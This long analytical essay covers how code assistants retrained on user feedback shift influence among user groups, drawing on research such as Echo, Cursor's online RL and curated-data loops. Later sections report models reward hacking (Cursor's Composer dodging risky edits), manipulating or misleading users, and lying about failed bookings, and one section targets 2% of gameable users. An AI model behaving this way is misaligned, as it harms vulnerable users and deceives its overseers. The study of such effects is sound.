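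The model describes the retraining loop if code replaces opinions and every user responds to the same source, the assistant. The assistant outputs the traffic-weighted average of what all users wrote in the previous round, so W_ij equals w_j for every user i.

*Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks* (Tian, Fontan and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's social power as the contribution of her initial opinion to the average of everyone's final opinions. Someone with a susceptibility of 1 has no social power. When everyone has equal traffic and hears only the shared average, the formula reduces to (1 − s_i)/Σ(1 − s_j), the same weight as in the anchored model. In other networks, power also depends on who listens to whom, and an easily influenced person can have a lot of it if many others follow her. So a novice whose popular project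 thousands of people copy could have far more influence than her share of the assistant's log suggests.

Tian and colleagues cite empirical studies suggesting that the Friedkin–Johnsen model describes human opinion formation more accurately than the older DeGroot model, in which people only average opinions and nobody returns to an initial one. These studies give some support for anchoring in general, but they are about opinions, not code.

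Anchoring is most doubtful for novices, since someone who learns to program with an assistant may adopt its style as her own. Suppose that in each round, each group's own practice moves a tenth of the way toward what the group has just written. In the running example, both groups then end up at about 0.92. The novices' original practice disappears, and the experts have more influence than before because their habits drift much more slowly.

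*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies people without permanent anchors. An AI system trains repeatedly on a weighted average of their beliefs, and they combine its output with what they hear from each other. Everyone ends up agreeing, whereas stubbornness usually leaves lasting disagreement, like the 0.64 and 0.96 above. The paper examines how close the consensus comes to the average of everyone's original information. If the system updates too quickly, it trains on beliefs it has just shaped, and no range of training weights reliably improves learning across the plausible social networks.

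In their equations, relying less on the AI gives people more influence only if they keep some of their own beliefs. Suppose two groups have equal weight in training, with reliance of 0.8 and 0.2, and the system updates almost immediately. If people otherwise stick to their own beliefs, the less reliant group supplies 73% of the consensus. If everyone also listens equally to everyone else, a group's reliance doesn't affect its share of the consensus.

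### Unequal reactions in performative prediction

Jin and colleagues found that whether retraining converges depends on the groups' average sensitivity. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents* (2022) tests this in a simulation. Twenty-five agents, each connected to its neighbors in a ring, try to agree on an estimate while their data react to it with different sensitivities. With squared error, the threshold for the average sensitivity is 1. At averages of 1.01, 1.05 and 1.1, the agents' disagreement and error grew without limit. Anchored users can't push the average above 1, because nobody moves past the suggestion, but users who add to their own practice could in principle push it that high.

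Qian and colleagues simulated text classification with 20 clients, giving the clients either equal or different sensitivities while keeping the average fixed. Spreading out the sensitivities had only a minor effect on accuracy and on how close training came to settling.

The simulations use additive reactions, so their results don't rule out that it matters which users are influenceable. In the simple additive model above, changing the groups' sensitivities from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2 keeps the average the same and leaves the stable point at 1. In the anchored model, the same change moves the stable point from 0.5 to 0.8. Each round still halves the remaining distance, so a test that measured only convergence would not detect the difference. Qian and colleagues did not measure whose data determined where the model settled.

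They prove that the distance between the stable point and the optimum cannot exceed a limit that depends on average sensitivities, and they note that clients with large weights and high sensitivities dominate this limit. The limit does not measure how much each client influences the stable point. In the running example, the novices supply 80% of the average sensitivity but have 20% of the weight at the stable point.

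Users may also differ in how quickly they react. Some programmers pick up a new model's habits within days, while others take months. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) analyzes several groups that react in the same way but with different delays. The first group responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. Under the usual condition for convergence, retraining reaches the same stable point as without delays, because at a stable point the current and previous models are the same. If the novices in the running example reacted one round late, the model would reach 0.665 after two retrainings instead of 0.725, but it would still settle at 0.8.

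Delays do matter before the assistant reaches the stable point. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants that had identical starting data but reacted at different speeds. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37% more favorable predictions than the slowest, and the gap then disappeared. Waiting for all groups to catch up before each retraining reduced the early gap only to 2.09%. If a company replaced its assistant every few months, users might spend most of their time in this early phase, and quick reactions would matter more than they do at the stable point.

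### Echo, a system that trains on corrected code

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest commercial example of training on final text. The system trains the completion model in CodeBuddy, which more than 10,000 developers at Tencent Cloud use every day. When a developer's editor requests a completion, Echo records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks what appears between these two blocks, whether the developer accepts the suggestion, edits it or writes something else. Tracking stops when the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding blocks, and the code then between the blocks becomes the training target. A second language model shortens this code to a reasonable length for a suggestion, and further checks remove invalid or unsafe code.

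Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside Tencent Cloud it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had learned more than one company's conventions. But during those months the team was also improving how it selected and cleaned the data, and its main experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 samples. The results show that corrected code is useful for training, but not where repeated retraining would settle or whose style the model moved toward.

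Dong and colleagues assume that users turn flawed suggestions into correct code because they are responsible for the result. If Echo's users are anchored, those who do this most have the most influence per sample, because replacing a suggestion trains the model on their own practice, while leaving it unchanged trains the model on its own output. By the end of the period, AI-generated code made up 38.3% of the developers' code. The model's average pull on them is probably lower, since some of this code will have matched what they were about to type.

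The 50,000 samples are less than 2% of the requests CodeBuddy handles in a day, so the choice of samples matters a lot. The team adjusts the mix by the properties of each sample, not by user. It uses fewer very short and very long completions and more medium-length ones, which favors developers who write self-contained blocks of logic.

Echo also uses fewer edits with high perplexity, which are edits that are improbable under a language model. This filter is meant to exclude oddities such as large pasted blocks, but it could also exclude developers whose style is far from the model's. In the first round of the running example, the experts' code is four times as far from the model as the novices' code. If the filter removed half of the experts' samples, the stable point would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. The experts' code would still be twice as far from the model as the novices', so the filter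 would continue to remove it. Whether this happens in Echo depends on how much of the improbable code is accidental and how much reflects the deliberate preferences of experienced developers.

The tracking window could also make some users look more influenced than they are. If a developer accepts a suggestion, works in another file and comes back an hour later to rewrite it, Echo records the original suggestion as her final code, though the rewrite may produce new samples. Dong and colleagues raise the related concern that the code left in the gap may be a quick workaround rather than what the developer considers right.

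## Training only on accepted suggestions: frequent acceptance against selectivity

Echo trains on all the final text in a file, including code that developers write after rejecting a suggestion. A simpler rule trains only on the places where the user accepted a suggestion. People who accept often then supply more of the data, so this rule seems to give back influence to the users who lose it under Echo. How much they gain depends on what they do after accepting. If they leave suggestions unchanged, selectivity also matters, and can matter more than frequent acceptance. The worked numbers in this section are illustrations calculated for this text.

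### Adding the filter to the anchored model

Suppose first that users edit what they accept and that the company trains on the edited text. Group g now supplies data in proportion to w_g a_g, its traffic share times its acceptance rate. If its accepted text still has the form (1 − s_g)b_g + s_g θ, the stable point is

θ_S = Σ w_g a_g(1 − s_g)b_g / Σ w_g a_g(1 − s_g)

In the example with equal traffic and pulls of 0.8 and 0.2, training on all text settled at 0.8, close to the experts' practice. If novices accept 31.9% of suggestions and experts 26.2%, the rates GitHub found for its least and most active users, training only on accepted suggestions moves the stable point only to 0.77. The novices would have to accept suggestions four times as often as the experts to have the same weight.

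If each group's acceptance rate equals its pull, so that novices accept 80% of suggestions and experts 20%, the stable point is 0.5. A user's weight is then proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the user's pull, and is largest when s is 0.5. A user with that pull has about one and a half times the weight of a novice or an expert, while a user with a pull of 0.95 has less than a third of a novice's weight. So even when acceptance and pull match perfectly, the most easily influenced users don't have the most influence. The assumption is also extreme, since Jiang and colleagues found hardly any relation between how readily developers accept suggestions and how much they edit them.

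The formula fails if users never edit what they accept. Accepted text then has a pull of 1, every weight is zero, and the log contains only the model's own output. Users contribute only their choice of which suggestions to accept.

### Suggestions accepted unchanged

Let π(y) be the fraction of the time that the model makes suggestion y in a certain kind of place in the code, and let A_g(y) be the probability that group g accepts y when it appears. A model that reproduces the accepted data will make suggestion y in proportion to

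π_next(y) ∝ π(y) Σ w_g A_g(y)

The sum is the average acceptance of y across all users. With two suggestions, each retraining multiplies the ratio of X's probability to Y's by the ratio of their average acceptances. Even a small difference in average acceptance compounds, so the model eventually makes only the suggestion with the higher average, whereas the anchored model settles on a compromise between the groups.

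A group that accepts every suggestion at the same rate adds the same constant to each suggestion's average acceptance rate. It therefore doesn't affect which suggestion wins, however much of the data it supplies, but it does slow the process. Suppose experts accept X 10% of the time and Y 40%. If they were the only users, Y would go from half of all suggestions to over 90% in two rounds. If 60% of the traffic came from people who accepted both at 47.5%, the same shift would take seven rounds.

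The next table gives two less extreme cases.

| Case | Suggestion | Novices accept | Experts accept | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Novices have 60% of traffic | X | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| | Y | 45% | 40% | 43% |
| 2. Equal traffic | X | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |
| | Y | 10% | 30% | 20% |

In case 1, if the model starts with equal shares of X and Y, novices supply 74% of the accepted data. They slightly prefer X, but the model settles on Y, whose share is 56% after one retraining and over 90% after ten. At the end, novices still supply 63% of the data, all of it Y. An engineer who checked only who supplied the data would wrongly conclude that novices had decided the outcome.

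In case 2, both groups prefer their favorite by 6 to 1, but the novices accept twice as often as the experts. Their more frequent acceptance decides the result here. X makes up more than 90% of suggestions after five rounds, and the experts end up rejecting 95% of what they see.

In both cases, a group's influence is its traffic share times the difference between its two acceptance probabilities. In case 1 this is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for the novices and 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 for the experts, so the experts have four times as much influence. In case 2 it is 0.25 for the novices and 0.125 for the experts. The two groups in case 2 are equally selective when measured by the ratio of their acceptance probabilities, but this training rule depends on the difference in percentage points, which is twice as large for the novices.

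The acceptance rate limits how large that difference can be. If a user sees X and Y equally often and accepts 10% of suggestions overall, the difference is largest when she accepts 20% of one and none of the other. A user who accepts 90% has the same 20-point limit, which she reaches by accepting all of one and 80% of the other. The limit is highest for users who accept half of what they see. At GitHub's rates, it would be 64 points for the least active users and 52 for the most active. The least active users therefore have slightly more room to influence the model, but a moderate difference in selectivity would outweigh that.

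If the assistant always shows the more common suggestion, the outcome depends on the starting point, as it does with training on all text, because users never get to accept the other suggestion. In case 1, a model that started with 51% X would show only X, collect only acceptances of X, and keep showing X, even though the average user would accept Y more often. A suggestion also can't spread if the model never makes it.

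A real model's suggestions also depend on the surrounding code. If novices' files look different from experts', the model can settle on X in one kind of file and Y in the other, because the outcome in each depends on the traffic shares within that kind of file.

### Choosing one of several candidates

An assistant can also show several suggestions at once and train on the one the user picks. Image generators already work this way. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how Midjourney offers four images for a prompt and the user enlarges a favorite. The public dataset JourneyDB includes only the enlarged images, so anyone who trains on it is training on users' choices.

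They model this by drawing K candidates from the current model and letting the user pick candidate x with probability proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) expresses how much she likes it. The next model reproduces the picks. All users share one reward function. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (variance of e^r) / (maximum of e^r)

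The average reward can't rise forever, so its variance must shrink to zero. The model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward among those it could produce at the start. For large K, t rounds of retraining have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of strength 1/t for departing from the original model.

They also tested this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Each round generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed a plane, the generator produced almost only planes within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its predicted class. This reward didn't explicitly favor any class, but the class proportions still became more unequal, presumably because the classifier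 was more confident about some classes than others. Programmers who preferred tidy-looking code could similarly skew which library an assistant suggests.

### Two groups with different favorites

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, extend the analysis to users who disagree. Each pick uses reward r₁ with probability q and reward r₂ otherwise, so q can stand for the first group's share of all choices. When K is large, the update is

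p_next(x) = p(x) [q e^r₁(x)/Z₁ + (1 − q) e^r₂(x)/Z₂]

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of e^r₁ and e^r₂ over the model's current output. Dividing by these averages is what distinguishes this rule from the acceptance filter. Every choice produces exactly one training example, whether the user would gladly have accepted all of the candidates or hardly any. It also protects rare suggestions. As the first group's favorite becomes common, Z₁ rises and each further choice by that group increases the favorite's share by less.

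The result is that both favorites survive, in proportions near the groups' shares of choices. How near depends on what Falahati and colleagues call leakage, which is the extent to which each group also rewards the other's favorite. Let κ₁ be e^r₁ for the second group's favorite divided by e^r₁ for the first group's own favorite, and define κ₂ the same way for the second group. (The general definition allows for some variation among outputs that are nearly as good as the favorite.) If the first favorite's share settles, it lies between

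(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂)

If neither group rewards the other's favorite at all, both limits equal q. If q is greater than κ₁ and less than 1 − κ₂, neither favorite can disappear.

Falahati and colleagues interpret the limit without leakage as a weighted Nash bargain, the mixture that maximizes the product of the two groups' gains, with each gain raised to the power of the group's share of choices. How much a group gains from its favorite only multiplies this product by a constant, which doesn't change where the maximum lies, so a group that cares more strongly about its favorite doesn't get more of the mixture.

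For just two suggestions, we can solve for the first favorite's share exactly when K is large:

share = q/(1 − κ₂) − (1 − q)κ₁/(1 − κ₁)

(If this is below 0 or above 1, one favorite disappears.) To apply it to the two cases above, we treat the acceptance ratios as the strength of each group's preference. In case 2, each group rewards the other's favorite a sixth as much as its own, so X and Y each make up half of the suggestions, whereas under the acceptance filter all of them were X. If users could also dismiss all candidates, and novices therefore made two-thirds of the choices, X would settle at 73%.

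In case 1, X still disappears, even though novices make 60% of the choices. They are almost indifferent (κ₁ = 0.9), so they usually choose whatever the model offers most. Counting each choice once removes the advantage of accepting often, but selective users still have more influence.

The proof also assumes that every other output loses share in each round, so it does not cover a compromise that both groups find acceptable. Suppose that in case 2 there is a third way to write the code, and both groups reward it 70% as much as their own favorite. It would replace both favorites, because the threshold in this example is about 58%. The assistant could therefore settle on a familiar form that nobody objects to, even though it is nobody's first choice.

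### The number of candidates

The coexistence of both favorites depends on users having many candidates to choose from, which editors seldom offer. Suppose the first group makes 60% of the choices and both groups prefer their favorite by 6 to 1. X then settles at these shares:

| Candidates shown | Share of X at the stable point |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 4 | About 77% |
| Very many | 64% |

With two candidates, a choice makes a difference only when one is X and the other is Y. The majority makes more of these choices whatever the current shares are, so its favorite keeps gaining share. With many candidates, a minority user will usually find her favorite on the list even after it has become rare. With four candidates, the minority must make about 32% of the choices to keep its favorite from disappearing, compared with about 14% when there are very many.

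Falahati and colleagues prove their main results for a very large number of candidates, K, and show that the error in the update shrinks roughly as √(log K / K) for outputs near the favorites. In their simulations with 16 to 1,024 candidates, the results hardly changed above 256. An editor that shows two or three completions is far below that range, and its users' choices may produce something close to majority rule.

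### Experiments with competing preferences

When Falahati and colleagues ran the large-K update numerically, the shares stayed within the predicted limits. With q = 0.1 and favorites fairly close together, for example, the share was 0.090, between limits of 0.082 and 0.102. In another simulation, they gradually brought the two favorites closer, and the model eventually went from two clusters to a compromise between them.

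The results with the CIFAR-10 image generator fit the theory less well. Falahati and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the images were spread over the ten classes. Entropy is 0 if all images belong to one class, 0.69 if two classes are equally common, and 2.30 if all ten are. A single preference gave 0.03, two equally frequent preferences 1.10, and five 1.69. But when one of two preferences governed only 30% of choices, entropy was 0.04. A 30–70 split would have given 0.61, so the minority's class had almost disappeared. It survived when the minority preference governed 40% of choices. Falahati and colleagues describe these results as partial collapse toward the dominant preference. Their limits don't explain why the class almost disappeared at 30%, unless there was far more leakage between the two classes than one would expect.

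In a test of the loop on text, a small GPT-2 model kept a wide range of output lengths when half of the choices favored one length and half another, and the range grew as the two targets moved apart. In a test closer to commercial practice, Qwen-2.5-1.5B was retrained for 30 rounds on outputs selected for helpfulness, for safety, or for helpfulness half of the time and safety the other half. Selecting for only one made the other worse, while splitting the selection between them maintained both and produced more varied wording.

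In a further test with three automatic judges of image quality, variation in the qualities a judge rewarded survived mainly when that judge took part in the selection. Similarly, a code assistant would probably lose much of the variation that matters to a group of programmers who never use the candidate list. However, these experiments all used formulas, classifiers and other models with fixed preferences in place of human users.

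### Preferences that follow the model

Users may come to like what they see often. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to the model by Ferbach and colleagues. After each round, users' shared preference moves a small step toward the generator's average output. When training uses only the chosen outputs, any output with a large enough initial lead in both the generator and users' preferences takes over. On CIFAR-10, users who initially preferred planes drove the share of planes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, the generator moved toward cats.

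Wei and colleagues use one preference for everybody, so their results don't show which users matter. A variation on Case 1 illustrates what might happen with two groups. If the experts behave as before but novices accept each suggestion at 0.9 times its current share of the model's output, novices accept 45% of X when X makes up half of the suggestions, and 81% when it makes up nine-tenths. X then wins if it starts above 61%, and Y wins otherwise. The novices no longer favor either suggestion for its own sake, but they can keep an early leader ahead even if the experts prefer the other suggestion.

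Including fixed data in every training set counteracts this. If 20% of every training set in case 2 is old code in which X and Y are equally common, X settles at 78% instead of 100%. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough outside data there is only one stable point, whatever the starting model and preferences. In their experiment with 90% outside data, the class proportions stayed nearly even. But with the sharpness of choice they used in the experiments, the proof applies only if users chose no more than about one example in ten billion. They call their constants worst-case, and the experiments suggest that much less outside data is enough. Even when half of the data came from users' choices, four classes that users had not preferred at the start still had 6% to 8% each after 20 rounds, compared with 10% in an even split.

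### When the model decides what the company sees

Missing information about rejected cases can also mislead retraining when users don't react to the model at all. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies lenders who know every applicant's financial history but learn whether someone repays only if they grant the loan. The lender's model decides whether to grant it by comparing a score with a threshold.

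In the simplest example, every applicant would repay. 90% of applicants have the feature x = −1 and the rest have x = +1. The model's score is θx, with θ between 0 and some maximum B, and the lender accepts applicants who score at least zero. A lender who could see all outcomes would set θ to 0, the best fit, because a higher θ would predict that most applicants are bad risks. But a model with any positive θ accepts only the applicants with x = +1. Because they all repay, retraining on them pushes θ to B, the value furthest from the right answer. The lender keeps rejecting 90% of applicants and never sees evidence that this is a mistake.

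Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the training data and estimating lower and upper limits on each one's chance of repaying from similar applicants the lender accepted earlier. The model then minimizes a worst-case loss within those limits. They prove that the model stays within a bounded distance of the stable point that a lender with complete data would reach, but not that it converges. In a simulated lending market with 400 rounds of retraining, their method came closer to that point than any of the alternatives they tested. Reusing data from earlier models without such limits performed almost the same as training only on the latest accepted applicants. A company that only accumulated old acceptance logs might also see little improvement.

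Users of a code assistant determine which of the suggestions the model shows them enter the log, so users with different habits filter the data differently. In lending, a single rule filters everyone. The missing information is also easier to recover in a code assistant than in lending. A lender can't observe how a rejected applicant would have handled the loan, but an editor can record what a programmer writes instead of a rejected suggestion, as Echo does.

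## When acceptance is the reward

A company that trains only on accepted suggestions throws away the rejections. Reinforcement learning can use both, by rewarding the model for each acceptance and penalizing it for each rejection. It also lets the model learn when to show nothing. People who accept often then gain a kind of influence that they lack when the company trains only on accepted text, because their acceptances help decide whether a suggestion appears at all. Whether this affects everybody else depends on how well the model can tell users apart. (As before, the novices and experts are invented, and the worked numbers are illustrations calculated for this text.)

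### How Cursor trains Tab

Cursor's autocomplete, Tab, runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains the model on users' responses while it is in service:

1. The current model reads the code and either shows a suggestion or stays silent. Its choices are partly random, so it tries different actions in similar situations.
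2. Cursor records whether the user accepts and turns the response into a reward.
3. A training step makes actions that earned a high reward more likely and actions that earned a low one less likely.
4. Cursor gives users the updated model and starts again.

Rolling out a new version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor needs fresh data because the training formula is valid only for actions chosen by the model that it is updating:

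gradient of the average reward = average of R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s, θ)

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π is the probability that model θ takes that action, and R is the reward. Jain illustrates the reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

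so it pays to show a suggestion only if users will accept it more than 25% of the time. The reward that Cursor really uses is more complicated. It takes account of the suggestion's size and of the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes on similar traffic, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so on balance Tab dropped suggestions they would have rejected. Jain gives no breakdown by type of user, and the total could have stayed the same while some users accepted more suggestions and others accepted fewer.

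The formula also treats the mix of coding situations as fixed. Training accounts for whether a user will accept a suggestion, but not for how the suggestion changes the code she writes later. Her pull therefore doesn't directly affect the reward. In the simple version, a user who accepts a suggestion and then rewrites it completely counts as much as one who leaves it in place.

### One threshold for novices and experts

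Suppose novices would accept a certain suggestion 40% of the time and experts 15%, and the two groups generate equal traffic. The average acceptance rate is then 27.5%, which is above the 25% threshold, so a model that can't tell the groups apart learns to show the suggestion to both. The novices' acceptances in effect determine what the experts see, even though the experts reject the suggestion 85% of the time and their average reward is −0.10.

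A group's contribution to the decision is its traffic share times its acceptance rate minus the threshold. For novices this is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, and for experts it is 0.5 × (−0.10) = −0.05. The total is positive, so the model shows the suggestion to everyone, and it would still do so if experts had 59% of the traffic. If they had more than 60%, the model would show it to nobody, even though novices accept it often enough to justify showing it to them.

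The company's choice of threshold also affects the result. With the same users and habits, a threshold of 30% instead of 25% would leave the assistant silent for everyone. A company might choose the figure to reduce distraction without realizing that it was also favoring one group of users over another.

As under the acceptance filter, a user who accepts everything at the same rate has no effect on which of two suggestions wins, because that depends on users' selectivity. But the overall acceptance rate now determines whether users get a suggestion at all, so if her rate is above the threshold, she pushes the assistant toward showing either one rather than nothing.

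### When the model can tell users apart

Now suppose the surrounding code reveals whether the user is a novice or an expert. The model then shows the suggestion only to novices, and the average reward per request rises from 0.025 to 0.075. By this measure, experts benefit too, because showing them nothing earns 0, while the unwanted suggestion earned −0.10.

The change looks even better on a dashboard, where the acceptance rate rises from 27.5% to 40% although no user has changed her habits. But the number of accepted suggestions falls by 27%, because the experts no longer get the suggestions they would have accepted.

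With equal traffic from the two groups, the cue only has to be right more than 60% of the time for the model to learn to treat them differently. If it is right 80% of the time, users who look like novices accept the suggestion 35% of the time on average and those who look like experts accept it 20% of the time, so the model shows it only to users who look like novices. Novices then supply 91% of the acceptances in this context, up from 73%, and with a perfect cue they supply all of them.

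Once experts no longer appear in the log, retraining is unlikely to make the model show them suggestions again. Suppose a later version writes better code, and experts would now accept its suggestion 35% of the time. If the model always stays silent with them, the log contains no evidence of this, much as a lender who rejects an applicant never learns whether he would have repaid. Cursor's method relies on some randomness to avoid this, but the model shows experts fewer suggestions as its probability of staying silent rises. Deliberately showing the suggestion to 1% of experts would reduce the reward by an average of only 0.001 per expert request in the example.

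Cursor has met a related problem in its agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, a post from March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, the model behind the agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and at one point the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Editing rates would have fallen steeply if the team hadn't noticed and changed the reward. Earlier, Cursor had discarded examples in which the model gave a tool an invalid command, and the model learned to issue such commands on tasks where it was likely to fail.

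Jackson and colleagues don't report that the model behaved this way with some users more than others. But a model that could recognize demanding users would have the same incentive to avoid risk with them in particular.

### Filters that decide who sees a suggestion

Some assistants use a separate filter to decide whether to show a suggestion. An early version of Copilot had one, according to Parth Thakkar, who reverse-engineered the extension for *Copilot Internals*. It calculated a score from 11 inputs, including the programming language, the last character before the cursor and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, the extension didn't request a suggestion. Jain's best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance, but GitHub hasn't confirmed this.

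de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, list the filter's weights. The input that seems to correspond to the previous response has a weight of 0.997, which would multiply the odds by about 2.7. A place in the code that scored 10% after a rejection would score 23% after an acceptance, so only a user who had just accepted something would see a suggestion there. (There is some doubt about this input. de Moor and colleagues call it the "previous filter label" and write that it depends on an existing filter, so it may not be the user's response at all.)

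If Thakkar's reading is right, a user's acceptance rate counts twice for borderline suggestions, because it affects both how many the user sees and how many of those they accept. Suppose borderline suggestions are rare, and that novices accept 40% of all suggestions and experts 15%. Novices have accepted the previous suggestion 40% of the time, so they see 40% of the borderline ones and accept 40% of those, or 16% of the total. Experts see 15% and accept 15% of those, or about 2% of the total. If both groups have equal traffic, novices supply 88% of the acceptances of borderline suggestions, compared with 73% if every borderline suggestion were shown.

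Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, built a more elaborate filter from two weeks of Copilot logs covering 535 programmers at Microsoft. Before generating a suggestion, the filter uses the code and the user's recent behavior to predict whether the user would accept one. If that prediction is too uncertain, it generates the suggestion and predicts again with the suggestion as an added input. One of the paper's examples is a programmer who has rejected the last 30 suggestions and is unlikely to accept the next. GitHub later put a minimal version of the method into Copilot.

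On past data, the filter could have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions shown to users. Users had rejected 91.3% of those, and the other 8.7% make up about a fifth of all accepted suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues estimate that the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to 45.6%, but they expect this estimate to be too high. Calculating the rate from their own figures gives about 38%. A company that judged the filter by acceptance rate alone would see a large improvement either way, but would not see which users had lost suggestions they would have accepted.

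Adding the programmer's identity improved the filter only a little. The chance that it ranked a random accepted suggestion above a random rejected one rose from 78.0% to 79.5% when it had the user's identity and data from her other sessions. Without her identity, it still had her previous five actions, so it could often treat frequent and infrequent acceptors differently.

Recent acceptance also mattered most in Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*. Their filter uses telemetry (automatic records of things like typing speed, pauses and earlier responses) and not the code itself. After they added it to an editor plugin at their research center, it blocked 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

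Removing bad suggestions can't account for the whole increase. If the filter had blocked 35% of requests without losing a single acceptance, the rate would have reached only about 28%. Developers accepted 486 suggestions, up from 427, out of slightly fewer requests. They may have become more receptive because the tool interrupted them less, or they may have been getting used to it or working on different tasks. The study compared two periods without randomization, and only nine developers used the plugin long enough to contribute much data.

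de Moor and colleagues had less success in a two-week test with 34 developers. Their best filter blocked about a third of requests, but users accepted 1.44% of what remained, hardly more than the 1.42% that they accepted with almost no filtering. Their training data are more interesting for the question of who has influence. They counted every suggestion that a developer had requested with a keyboard shortcut as one worth showing, even if she then rejected it. Such rejected requests made up 47% of the positive examples in their test data. Under this rule, a selective user who asks for suggestions and turns most of them down still tells the filter that she wants to see them.

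### Singling out 2% of users

All these systems make it possible to treat a small group differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how differently a model can treat such a group. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small chat model, in rounds. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by other language models, the simulated users rated the conversations thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the next model on those ratings.

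In one of the four settings, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist, about temptations such as drug use or violence. Williams and colleagues divided these users into "gameable" ones, who gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior, and others, who did not. The background text contained clues to a user's type, such as a description of her as overly dependent on the chatbot or as able to make her own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior with them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to do this when the text didn't describe the gameable users as gullible, as long as something distinguished them.

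A majority of 98% couldn't prevent this because the model could treat the two groups differently. Suppose encouraging harmful behavior gets a reward of +1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else. If the model had to treat everyone alike, the average reward for encouragement would be −0.96, and training would eliminate it. If the model can recognize the 2%, it can encourage only them without losing reward from the others. The group's size then affects how quickly the model finds this strategy, but not whether the strategy increases its reward.

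Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) didn't reveal the problem, since the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same on them as before training. In the therapy setting, adding general safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better there. But in a ticket-booking setting, the same kind of filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings and led it to talk users out of booking instead.

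The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. The simulated users followed instructions about what to reward, and differences in their background text may have been easier to detect than differences between real people. Some later research involves real participants but tests a different situation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful, so training on those ratings would not have discouraged the manipulation.

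### What carries over to code completion

The same incentive exists when the reward is based on acceptance. Suppose 2% of users accept long, plausible-looking completions without reading them, and do so 60% of the time, while everyone else accepts such completions 10% of the time. The average acceptance rate is 11%, so under Jain's illustrative reward, a model that can't distinguish between users doesn't show these completions. A model that can recognize the 2% shows the completions only to them and earns an average reward of 0.35 per completion shown. Those users then supply all the data on these completions, and the company's overall figures barely change.

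Williams and colleagues cite research by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct, including on coding questions. Acceptance is an even weaker check than a considered rating, because programmers often press Tab before running or even reading the code.

Other parts of the result apply less well to code completion. The therapy chatbot received a description of each user, whereas a completion model sees mostly code, which may be a poor guide to how carefully the user checks suggestions. Recent acceptances would be a better guide, if the company gives them to the model. Autocomplete also involves no conversation in which the model could flatter or persuade the user. And bad code often fails to compile or breaks a test, so rewarding only code that survives for some time would remove part of the incentive to show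 it to careless users. The incentive would remain for code with faults that nobody notices, such as a security hole.

A coding agent is closer to the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained, because it talks to the user and may report on work she hasn't watched. Their booking chatbot did this when it claimed that a failed booking had succeeded.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a few users' votes can change what everyone receives from a model trained on feedback.

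## Whose data enters the log, and who keeps using the tool

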